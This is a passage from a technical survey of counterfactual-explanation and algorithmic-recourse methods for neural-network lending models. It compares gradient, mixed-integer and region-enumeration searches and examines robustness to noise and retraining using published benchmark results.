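If s = 0, the first term is DeepFool's step multiplied by 2ηλ‖∇f(x′)‖₂². In the example with λ = 1 and η = 0.01, the first move is (0.04, 0.02), which is 2.5% of the full linear step. Raising λ to 100 with the same η would make the move 2.5 times as long as the full linear step, so a heavier penalty requires a smaller step size.

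The second term pulls x′ back towards the applicant, which lets gradient descent reverse earlier moves. DeepFool has no such term. With squared Euclidean distance, the two terms balance only where δ is parallel to the gradient at x + δ, a condition that SuperDeepFool has to impose separately. With λ = 100, the minimum in the example is at (1, 1.92), where the score is −0.04, and it approaches the true optimum (1, 2) as λ grows. Pawelczyk and colleagues' result that Wachter's method and DeepFool agree in the limit holds for a linear score, but a single kink is enough to make their answers differ. Wachter's method needs many gradient evaluations and can still end in the wrong local minimum, as it does in the two-unit network from the first section.

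#### Sparse and plausible counterfactuals

Gradient descent struggles with a limit on how many features may change, because the number of changed features jumps instead of varying smoothly. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, handle this with a proximal-gradient method. They divide the objective into a smooth part h, which contains the squared distance, the penalty for missing the desired class and a reward for resembling real members of that class, and an awkward part g, which contains the limits. From the current point xₜ, each step solves

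minimise ∇h(xₜ)·(x′ − xₜ) + ‖x′ − xₜ‖₂²/(2σ) + g(x′).

The method linearises h, uses the squared term to keep the step short, and leaves g exact. Without g, this is ordinary gradient descent with step size σ. If g allows at most two features to change, the method solves each step by taking the gradient step, clipping every feature to its permitted range, keeping the two changes that matter most and resetting the other features. It also adds momentum, which carries part of each move into the next, and shrinks σ over 200 steps.

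On networks with two layers of 20 neurons, the method found a valid counterfactual for all 100 test inputs in each of two datasets, taking roughly 0.06 to 0.13 seconds per counterfactual. It always changed two features, whereas a similar method with an L1 penalty changed about seven.

The theory guarantees only a critical point, where no small move helps, and a hard limit on how many features may change makes it easy for the search to stop at a poor one. If only one feature may change in the example, a search with short steps changes income first and can continue to (6, 0), although (0, 4) also changes one feature and requires a change a third smaller. Sadiku and colleagues' results for logistic regression suggest that this matters in practice. On housing data, their counterfactuals were 56% to 90% farther from the original inputs than those of a method built on convex optimisation, although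 that method changed 1.13 features on average and theirs changed 1.

### Exact search with a mixed-integer program

None of these methods can prove that a closer counterfactual doesn't exist. For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer program can. It encodes the whole network as linear inequalities plus one yes-or-no variable per hidden unit. Suppose a unit receives z, its output is y = max(0, z), and z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. Let a be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The encoding is

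y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. When a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. This encoding is exact, so minimising the cost subject to these inequalities and a score of at least 0 gives the true nearest counterfactual.

Trying every combination of values for the a's would take too long, so solvers use branch and bound. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex and gives a lower bound on the objective. Then they fix one a at 0 and at 1, compute a bound for each case, and discard any case whose bound is higher than the objective value of a counterfactual they have already found. Because the problem is NP-complete, this can still take exponential time in the worst case.

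The limits l and u determine how much the solver can discard. In the flipped network, if x₁ can range from −3 to 3, then z = x₁ − 1 lies between −4 and 2, and the first lower bound on the distance is 0.88, while the true distance is 1.50. But a linear step and a line search have already found a counterfactual at 1.53, so the solver only needs to consider x₁ between −1.53 and 1.53. This tightens l and u and raises the lower bound to 1.44, leaving little to search.

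Mohammadi and colleagues build their method around this effect. They start with a tiny distance ε, work out the limits for inputs that close, and have the solver look for a counterfactual there. If the solver proves that none exists, they look between ε and 2ε, then between 2ε and 4ε, and so on. Once an interval contains a counterfactual, they finish with a binary search inside it. Because the solver has proved that the rejected intervals contain no counterfactuals, the one it returns is farther away than the nearest by at most a chosen tolerance. The intervals eventually cover the whole permitted input space, so the method finds a counterfactual for everyone who has one.

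The simplest way to compute the limits is to push the smallest and largest possible values through the network layer by layer, but these limits soon become loose. In an example from the paper, two units compute x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, so their sum is always 0. The layer-by-layer method treats the units as independent and therefore allows any sum from −6 to 6. To account for the dependence between units, Mohammadi and colleagues solve two small linear problems per unit instead.

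They tested the method on networks with two layers of 10 neurons and three datasets on income, credit and recidivism. It was faster than DiCE, a gradient-based method, and found counterfactuals closer to the original inputs. On larger networks, DiCE was faster, and rounding errors in the solver caused some of the method's searches to fail, which weakened its guarantees. As they made the recidivism network deeper, the expanding search returned an answer for only 93.7% of people on average, while a variant that minimises the distance directly returned one for 99.1%.

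### Listing the linear regions

The search within one linear region is convex, so an exact method can solve it in each region and keep the best answer. The two-unit network has two regions, with scores x − 1 and −3x − 1. Searching both finds the nearer counterfactual, at x = −1/3, which was missed by following the slope.

*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) does this for whole networks. Its method, Polyhedral-complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations, lists all the regions in advance instead of walking from one to the next. It builds up on/off patterns one unit at a time and uses a linear program to check that some input produces each pattern. If no input can switch the first three units to off, on, on, it skips every longer pattern that begins this way. The method then cuts each region along the decision boundary and returns the closest point of any approved piece.

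On networks with three layers of seven neurons, this took 64 seconds per person on the Adult income data and 42 seconds on loan data. Wachter's method took under 0.3 seconds, but its counterfactuals were on average 11 times as far away on the Adult data and 6 times as far away on the loan data.

Those ratios overstate what an applicant would gain. The search treated categories as continuous, so an answer could change someone's marital status by a fraction of a category. When Villani and colleagues rounded each answer to whole categories and used a distance suited to categorical data, Wachter's method was only 4% and 2% worse among the answers that remained valid.

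They also tried two shortcuts. One samples points around the applicant and searches only the regions containing those points. It took 0.7 seconds, but its average distance on the loan data was about 300 times the minimum, far worse than Wachter's. The other searches only regions that contain real data. It took about half a second and matched the full search's average distance to four digits on both datasets.

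#### Searching only regions that contain data

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the same shortcut on much larger networks. They call a region live if it contains at least one approved example from the data. Their method finds the approved examples closest to the applicant, records which hidden units are on for each, and solves one small problem in each of the five nearest live regions. Every a is already fixed in each problem, so no branching is needed.

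They compared it with projected gradient descent on a Wachter-style objective, for networks with six hidden layers and three datasets.

| Neurons per layer | Time, live regions | Time, gradient descent | Extra distance, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5–1.0 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 12–150% |
| 100 | 4–10 s | 0.2–0.7 s | 0–84% |
| 200 | 15–19 s | 0.4–1.0 s | 7–85% |

The ranges cover the three datasets, and each average comes from only 20 people, so the smaller differences may be chance.

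Tsiourvas and colleagues also ran the full mixed-integer program with a limit of 60 seconds per person. With 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of time and returned counterfactuals two to four times as far from the person as those from gradient descent. With 100 or more, it returned no counterfactuals.

Searching only live regions gives up the guarantee of finding the closest counterfactual, which may lie in a region with no data. In the two-unit network, for example, the method returns 1 if nobody in the data has x ≤ −1/3. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the best live region falls exponentially as the number of regions searched grows. They see some benefit in the restriction because counterfactuals near real people tend to be more plausible. They can also enforce plausibility with a constraint that excludes points in unusually sparse surroundings.

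The method may add less as networks grow. If the regions are as small as those in Lee and colleagues' digit network, the closest point of a live region is almost the data point itself, and the method amounts to picking the most similar approved applicant. On one credit dataset, its counterfactuals were already only 5% to 10% nearer than the closest approved example, which takes a third of a second to look up.

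### Choosing a method

The first check is to run the network at the end of the linear step. If the bank approves there and the same hidden units are on as at x, one step is enough for a valid counterfactual, and a line search cannot shorten it. For a smooth network, the curvature margin from the previous section serves the same purpose as the check on hidden units.

If the step fails this check, one can repeat the linearisation with a step limit and a line search, and keep the smallest valid change found. Restarting from a few approved examples near the applicant guards against following the slope to the wrong piece of the boundary. This is the sensible default for networks with thousands of hidden units, provided the result isn't presented as the smallest possible change.

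Exact search is worth the computation when someone will rely on a claim that something doesn't exist, such as the claim that no change open to a loan applicant would get her the loan. On the evidence here, it suits networks with a few dozen hidden units. For networks with up to about a thousand, searching the live regions often gives a closer counterfactual than gradient descent within 20 seconds, but it can't support such a claim. Repeating the linearisation should come first in any case, because the distance it finds limits how far the exact solver has to search.

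## Using linear surrogates for recourse that survives noise and retraining

Suppose the applicant receives the true least-cost counterfactual, where the bank's network gives a score of exactly 0. She may need months to reach it. If her raise is slightly smaller than planned, or the bank retrains its network in the meantime, she can still end up on the refusing side.

Least-cost changes are fragile in this way because no smaller change would work. Let δ be the least-cost change that gets an applicant at x approved. For any small positive c, the change (1 − c)δ is smaller than δ, so the bank rejects the point x + (1 − c)δ. Someone who starts at x − cδ and makes the change δ ends up at that same point and is rejected. Since c can be arbitrarily small, δ fails for some people arbitrarily close to the applicant.

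The argument assumes, as does the theorem by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that a smaller version of any permitted change is also permitted and has a lower cost. Features that change only in whole numbers break the first assumption, so a counterfactual with discrete features may happen to lie some distance past the decision boundary. In their experiments on standardised data, shifts of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate least-cost recourse. Recourse for linear classifiers was the most fragile because the solver finds the exact minimum for them.

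### Noise in carrying out the advice

Let u be the difference between what the applicant was told to do and what she achieves. On a linear score with weights w, this noise changes the score by w·u. By the definition of the dual norm, noise of size at most ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖\* and no more. The advice therefore survives all such noise exactly when

f(x + δ) ≥ ε‖w‖\*.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove this rule, adjusting w if the features affect one another. Any method for ordinary recourse gives robust recourse if its target score is raised from 0 to ε‖w‖\*, so the closed forms and the integer program from earlier still apply.

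In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2, the gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 0.5), with an L2 norm of 1.12. Guarding against L2 noise of 0.1 raises the target to 0.112 and lengthens the L2 step from 1.79 to 1.89. When every feature can change, the extra distance is exactly ε. If the advice treats her income as fixed, noise can still lower it, and only time in the job can make up the loss. The step then grows from 4 to 4.22, so the same protection adds more than twice as much distance.

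On a neural network, the rule protects the applicant only if the surrogate is accurate. For example, suppose a bank scores applicants with f(x) = 0.05 − |x − 1|, which two ReLU units can compute, and so approves only inputs between 0.95 and 1.05. The linearisation at 0 is x − 0.95, so for ε = 0.1 the rule recommends 1.05, where the true score is 0 and any upward noise undoes the approval. No input is safe against noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, because the approved interval is only 0.1 wide. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that there can be no robust recourse for anyone even when everyone has recourse.

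For neural networks, the method uses gradient ascent on the network itself to find the worst-case noise, adjusts the advice, and repeats. Gradient ascent can miss the worst case, so the resulting advice is not guaranteed to withstand it. In tests, the advice held up against noise of 0.01 standard deviations but sometimes failed at 0.1 and above.

#### A failure probability instead of a worst case

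An applicant who misses her target is unlikely to miss it in the worst possible direction. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces PROBE, a method that treats the noise as random and lets her choose an acceptable failure rate.

Let x′ be a candidate counterfactual, and let the noise in each feature be independent and normal with standard deviation σ. To first order, the score after noise is f(x′) + ∇f(x′)·u, which is normal with mean f(x′) and standard deviation σ‖∇f(x′)‖₂. The probability that it falls below 0 is

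1 − Φ(f(x′) / (σ‖∇f(x′)‖₂)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a score of 0.2, σ = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 2, the fraction is 1 and the advice fails 16% of the time. On the boundary it fails half the time. For a failure rate of r, the score has to be σ‖∇f(x′)‖₂Φ⁻¹(1 − r), which comes to 0.33 for a rate of 5%.

This is the worst-case rule with ε = σΦ⁻¹(1 − r), or 1.64σ for a 5% rate. A worst-case guarantee against the same noise requires a much larger ε when there are many features. With 100 features, the ball needs a radius of about 11σ to contain the noise 95% of the time, although most of that noise is parallel to the boundary and doesn't invalidate the recourse.

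PROBE computes the gradient at the candidate rather than at the applicant's original input, and recomputes it as the search moves, so the linear approximation only has to be accurate over the length of the noise. If the curvature is at most 0.5, the Taylor remainder is at most 0.0025 for noise of length 0.1, but it can reach 0.25 for a step of length 1.

A kink near the candidate can still make the estimate wrong. In the running example, a candidate with x₁ just above 1 and x₂ = 2.4 has a score of 0.2 and a gradient of (0.2, 0.5), so with σ = 0.2 the formula gives a failure rate of 3%. But noise that lowers her income moves the candidate across the kink, where the slope for income is five times as steep, and the true rate is about 19%. Running the network on a few thousand noisy copies of the candidate would reveal the higher rate.

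The search uses gradient descent on Wachter's objective plus a penalty for exceeding the target failure rate. It should continue until the network's output is favorable and the estimated failure rate is no higher than the target, but the published pseudocode stops as soon as either condition holds. On three networks with a target of 35%, simulated noise invalidated between 25% and 35% of the counterfactuals, so the formula worked reasonably well on average.

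This protection required much larger changes to the input, though. For logistic regression on the Adult data, PROBE's failure rate was 34%, against 46% for Wachter's method, but its average L1 distance was 1.56, against 0.62. On a linear score, reducing the failure rate from 46% to 34% takes only about 0.03 of extra Euclidean distance. L1 and Euclidean distances aren't directly comparable, but much of PROBE's extra distance probably comes from its search rather than from the robustness.

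### Changes in the model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced the standard method for surviving retraining, called ROAR. It looks for the counterfactual that does best against the worst model the bank might switch to:

min over x′, max over v, of ℓ((w + v)·x′ + b) + λ‖x′ − x‖₁, with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ α.

Here v is the change in the weights, α limits its size, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the score falls. ROAR alternates between finding the v that most increases the current candidate's loss and moving the candidate one gradient step to lower the objective under those changed weights. The objective could in principle apply to any model, but ROAR solves it for a linear one. For a neural network, Upadhyay and colleagues first fit a linear surrogate with LIME, reasoning that a linear model approximates local behaviour well.

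With a linear score, the worst v has a closed form. It lowers the score by α‖x′‖\*, so if the intercept b stays fixed, the counterfactual survives every permitted change exactly when

w·x′ + b ≥ α‖x′‖\*.

The margin for retraining depends on the counterfactual, unlike the margin for noise, which depended on the weights. At (1.6, 0.8) with α = 0.1, it is 0.24 if each weight can change by up to 0.1 (an L∞ limit) and 0.16 if the absolute changes can add up to at most 0.1 (an L1 limit). For a counterfactual with 28 features all equal to 1, the margins would be 2.8 and 0.1, so the choice of limit matters far more with many features. The margin also depends on where zero is. With standardised features, zero is the average applicant, so the margin grows as the counterfactual moves away from that average, even if it stays close to the person asking for recourse.

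#### Algorithms with an optimality proof

ROAR's gradient steps may not reach the best answer. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give a greedy algorithm for the L∞ limit that provably does so on linear scores. The worst weight for a feature is wᵢ − α when the feature is positive and wᵢ + α when it is negative, so it changes only when the feature crosses zero. The algorithm works as follows:

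1. Compute the worst-case weights at the applicant's current features.
2. Take the feature with the largest worst-case slope and move it as far as the objective keeps improving.
3. If this would carry the feature past zero, stop it at zero, update its worst-case weight and return to step 2, dropping the feature if moving it further would no longer help.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose an applicant's standardised income is −0.5, its slope is 1 and α is 0.1. The worst-case slope is 1.1 until her income reaches zero and 0.9 afterwards, so from that point it may be better to change another feature with a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

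Kayastha and colleagues also let the bank supply a forecast of its next model, which may be wrong. The bank might, for instance, plan to tighten lending. The algorithm can then trade worst-case performance against performance when the forecast is right. In their experiments, accepting a slightly worse worst case often improved results a lot when the forecast was right.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, consider smaller sets of model changes. Under the L1 limit, the worst case changes only the weight of the feature with the largest absolute value in x′, by α. With d features and two possible signs, there are 2d candidates for the worst model. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best x′ among the points where that candidate is the worst. These points satisfy linear inequalities (the chosen feature has the right sign and no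 other feature is larger in absolute value), so each problem is convex. The algorithm returns the best of the 2d answers. This took 188 seconds per person on data with 7 features and 668 seconds with 28, while the greedy algorithm took under a millisecond.

#### What the proofs cover

Both optimality proofs apply to generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through a non-decreasing function, as logistic regression does. The proof by Kayastha and colleagues covers only advice that ignores the forecast or relies on it completely. Kyaw and colleagues state their theorem for every finite p ≥ 1, but their single-weight argument is correct only for p = 1, the only value they tested. For example, at x′ = (3, 4) with α = 0.1 and p = 2, changing one weight lowers the score by at most 0.4, but spreading the change over both weights can lower it by 0.5.

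When the model is a neural network, both algorithms first replace it with a linear approximation at the original input. The recourse they return is optimal for that surrogate against changes in the surrogate's weights, but the guarantee doesn't cover the bank's current network or any retrained version.

The min-max problem is convex for linear models with the cross-entropy loss that both papers use, although both call it non-convex. It is convex because the objective is a convex function of x′ for any fixed weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Kyaw and colleagues' counterexample is wrong because, over part of the range, it uses weights that raise the score where it needs weights that lower it.

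This makes robust recourse easier than the two papers suggest. Minimising the L1 cost subject to w·x′ + b ≥ α‖x′‖\* is a linear program under either an L1 or an L∞ limit. A standard solver can solve it directly, along with any linear constraints on what the applicant can change, whereas the two algorithms leave those constraints out and correct the answer afterwards. On linear models under the L1 limit, ROAR's objective was 21% to 2,500% above the optimum. Because the problem is convex, local minima can't explain this gap. ROAR's gradient steps probably handle the kinks in the objective badly.

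#### Results on neural networks

Kyaw and colleagues compared the algorithms on networks with layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, using LIME surrogates. They report the price, meaning the loss under the worst-case model plus λ times the L1 cost. These are the averages for the larger of the two values of λ they used on each dataset:

| Data | α | Kyaw and colleagues (L1 limit) | ROAR (L1 limit) | Kayastha and colleagues (L∞ limit) |
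|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 65.5 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 83.9 |
| Small business loans | 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.90 | 86.5 |
| Small business loans | 0.5 | 3.17 | 5.73 | 94.6 |

The algorithm that solves 2d problems had the lowest price in every setting tested, although this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Its price was slightly lower than ROAR's on the German data and much lower on the small business data.

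The last column is not comparable with the other two, because an L∞ limit of α permits far larger changes than an L1 limit of α. Its values also look capped. Common software limits the cross-entropy loss to 100, so they probably mean that the worst-case model gave most people almost no chance of approval. Yet Kyaw and colleagues also measured validity on the small business data, using the present network and one trained on later data. In that test the greedy algorithm offered the best trade-off between validity and cost, slightly ahead of their own method. The price was therefore a poor guide to how well the advice would work on models the bank might really use.

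No method reached a validity of 1 against worst-case models on these networks, although the new algorithm did so on logistic regression. Changing the surrogate from LIME to SmoothGrad cut the new algorithm's price from 1.12 to 0.30 on the small business data with α = 0.1, although Kyaw and colleagues say that prices barely changed. The figures varied widely between runs, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

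### Surrogate error inside the safety margin

Let g be the surrogate, f the present network and f_new the next one. The score that the applicant will eventually receive is

f_new(x′) = g(x′) + [f(x′) − g(x′)] + [f_new(x′) − f(x′)].

The first bracket is the surrogate's error, which the bank can measure today by running its network once. The second is the effect of retraining, which is not yet known. Robust methods set a positive g(x′) to cover the effect of retraining, but the surrogate's error can cancel that margin.

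In the running example with an L∞ limit of α = 0.1 and the L1 cost, the robust advice is (2.22, 0). The surrogate's score there is 0.22, but the network's is −0.76, so the bank would refuse her even without retraining. Raising α to 2/3 moves the advice to (6, 0). The surrogate's score is then 4, which appears to protect her against a change of up to 2/3 in every weight, but the network's score is 0, so any drop after retraining would reverse the approval.

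A larger margin can therefore hide surrogate error. The advice passes a validity test on the present network, so the bank may conclude that it is robust even though the approximation error has cancelled all the protection the margin was meant to give. The applicant is also worse off, because the same total change, made as (1, 5), would give her a true score of 1.5.

Something similar seems to have happened in the ROAR experiments. On the German credit data with an L1 cost, 78% of ROAR's counterfactuals for a neural network worked on the present network and 72% worked after retraining on corrected data. For logistic regression, the figures were 100% and 94%. Validity fell by six percentage points for both models, so most of the network's failures were present before retraining. Without a robustness margin, advice from the integer program on LIME surrogates worked on the present network only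 16% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues also chose λ to maximise validity on the present model, which favours using the margin to offset surrogate error.

In a more extreme case from Kayastha and colleagues, LIME's average fidelity to their network on the German data was 0.02, so the surrogate barely matched the network. Their algorithm still reached high validity, but with a higher recourse cost than a robust method that doesn't use LIME. On two other datasets, where fidelity was 0.54 and 0.93, their algorithm did as well as that method or better.

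Extra distance does not reliably protect a counterfactual anyway. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, retrained networks 100 times with a new random seed and 100 times with one training example removed. A counterfactual's distance from the original input explained at most 17% of the variation in how often the retrained networks rejected it, and at most 6% on five of the six datasets. Moving further past one boundary can bring the applicant closer to another, as it does in the approved strip between 0.95 and 1.05.

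Black and colleagues found that counterfactuals were more stable where the network's output was high and changed slowly. Their method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for such a point, using the real network to choose the direction. On the German credit data, it cut the failure rate from 56% to 7% when the network was retrained with new random seeds, but increased the average distance from 1.33 to 3.40.

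Removing the surrogate error before adding a margin is therefore better. The bank can repeat the linearisation until its real network classifies the counterfactual as approved, then set the margin using the gradient at that point, as PROBE does for noise. The current network's score at the final counterfactual shows how much protection is left against changes from retraining.

### Who should bear the cost of validity

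All these methods make the advice harder to carry out so that the bank can change its model freely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this puts the whole burden on the applicant, and suggest that banks share it by training networks that behave more linearly. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) go further in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, arguing that robustness itself can be unfair.

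They consider the many models that fit the data about equally well, any of which the bank might deploy next. For models flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training data, they prove that a larger share of these models approves a point when approved examples dominate more strongly around it. Robust advice therefore steers people towards regions full of approved applicants, which tend to reflect the majority group. In tests of three robust methods on 36 datasets, higher validity generally went with larger gaps between groups in the burden of recourse, which combines the effort recourse requires with how often the model rejects each group. These are correlations across methods and settings, so they don't show that every robust method would widen the gap.

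Ganesh and colleagues propose that the bank train k equally good models and deploy the one that honours the most advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular person with probability p, at least one of k independently drawn models does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 99.9%. Banks often already train many models to tune model settings, so the extra work may be modest.

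However, the formula describes one person, and the bank deploys one model for everyone. If ten people each had an independent 50% chance of their advice working under any given model, all ten pieces of advice would work under a single model 0.1% of the time, and under at least one of ten models about 1% of the time. Real outcomes are correlated, which should help, but Ganesh and colleagues didn't always reach full validity even when choosing among 100 models. They also note that developers can't yet sample evenly from all the equally good models, and that choosing a model this way protects applicants only at that bank. Robust advice, by contrast, may also help an applicant with other lenders.

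A bank could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that lending to someone who now looks likely to default can hurt both the lender and the borrower, for example when an applicant's working hours have fallen since she received the advice. The objection is weaker when she did exactly what the bank asked and only the model changed, though the new model may be based on better evidence about her risk.

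Choosing among equally good models won't fix advice based on a poor surrogate. If a linear step stops well short of the decision boundary, nearly all of those models are likely to reject the applicant, so p is close to 0. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, validity that started near zero stayed near zero even with 100 models to choose from.

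## How often linearised counterfactuals fail on the real network

Published failure rates for linear surrogates on neural networks range from 0% to 100%. Methods that don't use a surrogate also fail on many of the same networks, so a failure rate alone doesn't measure the approximation error.

Most studies test each method on both a linear model and a network. The gradient describes a linear model exactly, so any failure there has a cause other than linearisation error. The drop in validity from the linear model to the network gives a rough estimate of how many failures nonlinearity causes.

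### A comparison of 27 methods

The widest recent comparison comes from Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, the framework mentioned in the first section. On each dataset they trained a linear model and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They then ran each method on up to 50 test inputs that the model had refused. These are the validities on the linear model and on the network:

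| Method | COMPAS | Credit | Adult | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 0.780 | 1.000 → 0.720 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| CVAS | 1.000 → 0.880 | 0.980 → 0.820 | 0.960 → 0.980 | 1.000 → 0.978 |
| ROAR | 1.000 → 0.880 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.960 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| PROBE | 1.000 → 0.680 | 1.000 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 0.260 | 1.000 → 0.804 |
| Wachter | 1.000 → 0.740 | 1.000 → 0.700 | 0.680 → 0.440 | 0.980 → 0.957 |
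| DiCE | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

LARR is the greedy algorithm by Kayastha and colleagues from the previous section. It linearises the network once, at the original input, and never checks its answer on the network. On the COMPAS recidivism data it failed for everyone with the network, although it worked for everyone with the linear model. Counterfactuals did exist, since several other methods found one for each of the 50 people, at an average Euclidean distance of about 0.2 with features scaled between 0 and 1. The network was only slightly more accurate than the linear model at predicting recidivism (69% against 67%), so a surrogate can fail completely even on a network that gains very little from being nonlinear.

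Ahmed and colleagues drew four separate samples of people from the COMPAS data, and LARR's validity was 0.000 in every one. This rules out an unlucky sample, but they don't report repeating the test on other networks or say whether LARR returned changes that failed or no changes. LARR penalises every unit of change, so it recommends no change if the surrogate's slopes are small enough.

LARR did better on the other datasets, and in a separate test on German credit data its validity on the network was 1.000. These successes came partly from very large changes to the inputs. On the linear Boston model, LARR's changes were 3.5 times as large as those from Wachter's method, which is reasonable for a method that leaves a margin for retraining, but on the Boston network they were 7.5 times as large. On Adult, LARR's average distance rose from 0.30 with the linear model to 1.96 with the network.

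Long changes do have the advantage of transferring better to a network trained on different data. On the German data, all of LARR's counterfactuals also worked on a network trained on the South German version of the dataset, compared with 34% to 76% for the other six methods in that test.

CVAS, which builds its surrogate at the decision boundary, lost much less validity than LARR. But each test had only 50 people, so a validity of 0.880 means six failures and 0.820 means nine, and small differences between methods could be due to chance. CVAS also failed for a few people on the linear models, probably because it fits its surrogate to samples, and that fit is not exact even when the model is linear.

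A local surrogate can also be nonlinear. RBR, another method in the comparison, models the region around the input with probability densities instead of a hyperplane. Its counterfactuals had a validity of 1.000 on all of these networks, but they changed every feature.

In their tests of robust recourse, Kyaw and colleagues similarly found that every method they compared had lower validity on neural networks than on logistic regression. The recommended changes were also larger for networks.

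### Methods without a surrogate fail too

Wachter's method recomputes the real network's gradient at every step, so it never relies on a linear approximation far from the point where it was computed. Its validity still fell to 0.740 on COMPAS and 0.700 on Give Me Some Credit. On Adult, it failed for 32% of people even with the linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Those failures must come from the search itself, for example because the distance penalty stopped it before it reached the decision boundary.

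The running times suggest that many searches on the networks ran out of steps, since a search that stops when the decision flips takes longest when the decision never flips. For Wachter's method, the total time rose from 0.9 to 40 seconds on COMPAS and from 0.8 to 38 seconds on Credit, two datasets where validity fell sharply. On Boston housing, the time stayed at 0.8 seconds and validity barely changed.

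PROBE's times rose from 16 to 675 seconds on COMPAS and from 29 to 677 seconds on Adult. PROBE's formula gives an estimated failure rate above 50% for any score below 0. With a target of 35%, the published search can't stop by itself until the network assigns the desired class, so its failures were probably searches that reached a limit.

DiCE also uses gradient descent, and it succeeded for everyone on all four networks, taking about five to seven seconds per person. So gradient search can work on these networks with suitable settings and enough time. Ahmed and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper or code instead of tuning them for each network, and warn that many of the methods are highly sensitive to these settings.

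They take the drop in validity on COMPAS as a sign that many methods either rely implicitly on local linearity or handle the network's complicated gradients poorly. The first explanation fits LARR, one of their two examples, naturally. The other example, CFVAE, fell from 1.000 to 0.380, but it trains a generative model to produce counterfactuals and doesn't linearise anything. Another method, Gravitational, improved from 0.100 to 0.800 when the network replaced the linear model. A change in validity between two models can have many causes besides curvature.

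The figures also vary more between runs than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. ROAR's mean validity on the network was 0.995 over the four COMPAS samples, with a standard deviation of 0.009, but only 0.880 in the main results. That is six failures among 50 people, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 0.995. Wachter's method averaged 0.875 over the four samples, against 0.740 in the main results, and CFVAE averaged 0.770 against 0.380. Something other than the choice of people probably changed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the trained network or a setting.

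#### Costs that leave out the failures

On COMPAS, the average distance for Wachter's method was 0.162 with the linear model and 0.070 with the network. The network average appears to cover only the 37 people for whom the method succeeded, so it may not show that recourse requires smaller changes on the network.

Another method, Diverse Dist., found valid counterfactuals for all 50 people at an average distance of 0.191. If it also averaged 0.070 for those 37 people, it averaged about 0.54 for the other 13, nearly eight times as much. This fits the earlier finding that the people furthest from the boundary are the most likely to receive advice that fails, so leaving them out lowers the average distance reported for an unreliable method.

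A fair comparison would report the cost only for people for whom both methods succeeded, next to the share for whom each failed.

### Integer programming on LIME surrogates

Linear surrogates looked worse in earlier tests. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who introduced PROBE in 2022, also tested the integer program by Ustun and colleagues. They gave it the exact coefficients for logistic regression and a LIME surrogate for networks with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units.

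| Data | Success, logistic regression | Success, network | Cost relative to Wachter, logistic regression | Cost relative to Wachter, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| COMPAS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Credit | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The total absolute change is averaged only over people who received recourse. With exact coefficients, the integer program required smaller changes on average than Wachter's method on all three datasets. With LIME surrogates, its successful recourses on Adult and COMPAS required changes several times as large as Wachter's. The surrogates therefore seem to have made the changes too small for some people and too large for others, or sent them in the wrong direction. On Credit, the program's average change is still smaller, but it covers only 38% of people, while Wachter's method succeeded for everyone.

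An earlier test suggests that LIME isn't responsible for all of these failures. In 2021, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues tested the same integer program in *CARLA*, a software library for comparing recourse methods. With neural networks, its success rates were 0.28 on Adult and 0.07 on Credit. With logistic regression and exact coefficients, they were only 0.52 and 0.39. Linearisation error can't explain failures on a linear model, so the limits on the permitted changes or the way the library represented the features probably contributed.

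The PROBE tests ran this library's integer program on the same two datasets, and it succeeded on logistic regression for 98% and 100% of people. The difference between 0.39 and 1.00 on Credit is nearly as large as that between logistic regression and the network in the PROBE tests, so changes in the experimental set-up can matter about as much as the surrogate.

Neither study reports how it handled the problems with LIME described earlier, such as feature binning. The failure rates are evidence about LIME surrogates, and linearising the logit at the input could fail less or more often.

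#### Unequal limits on the change

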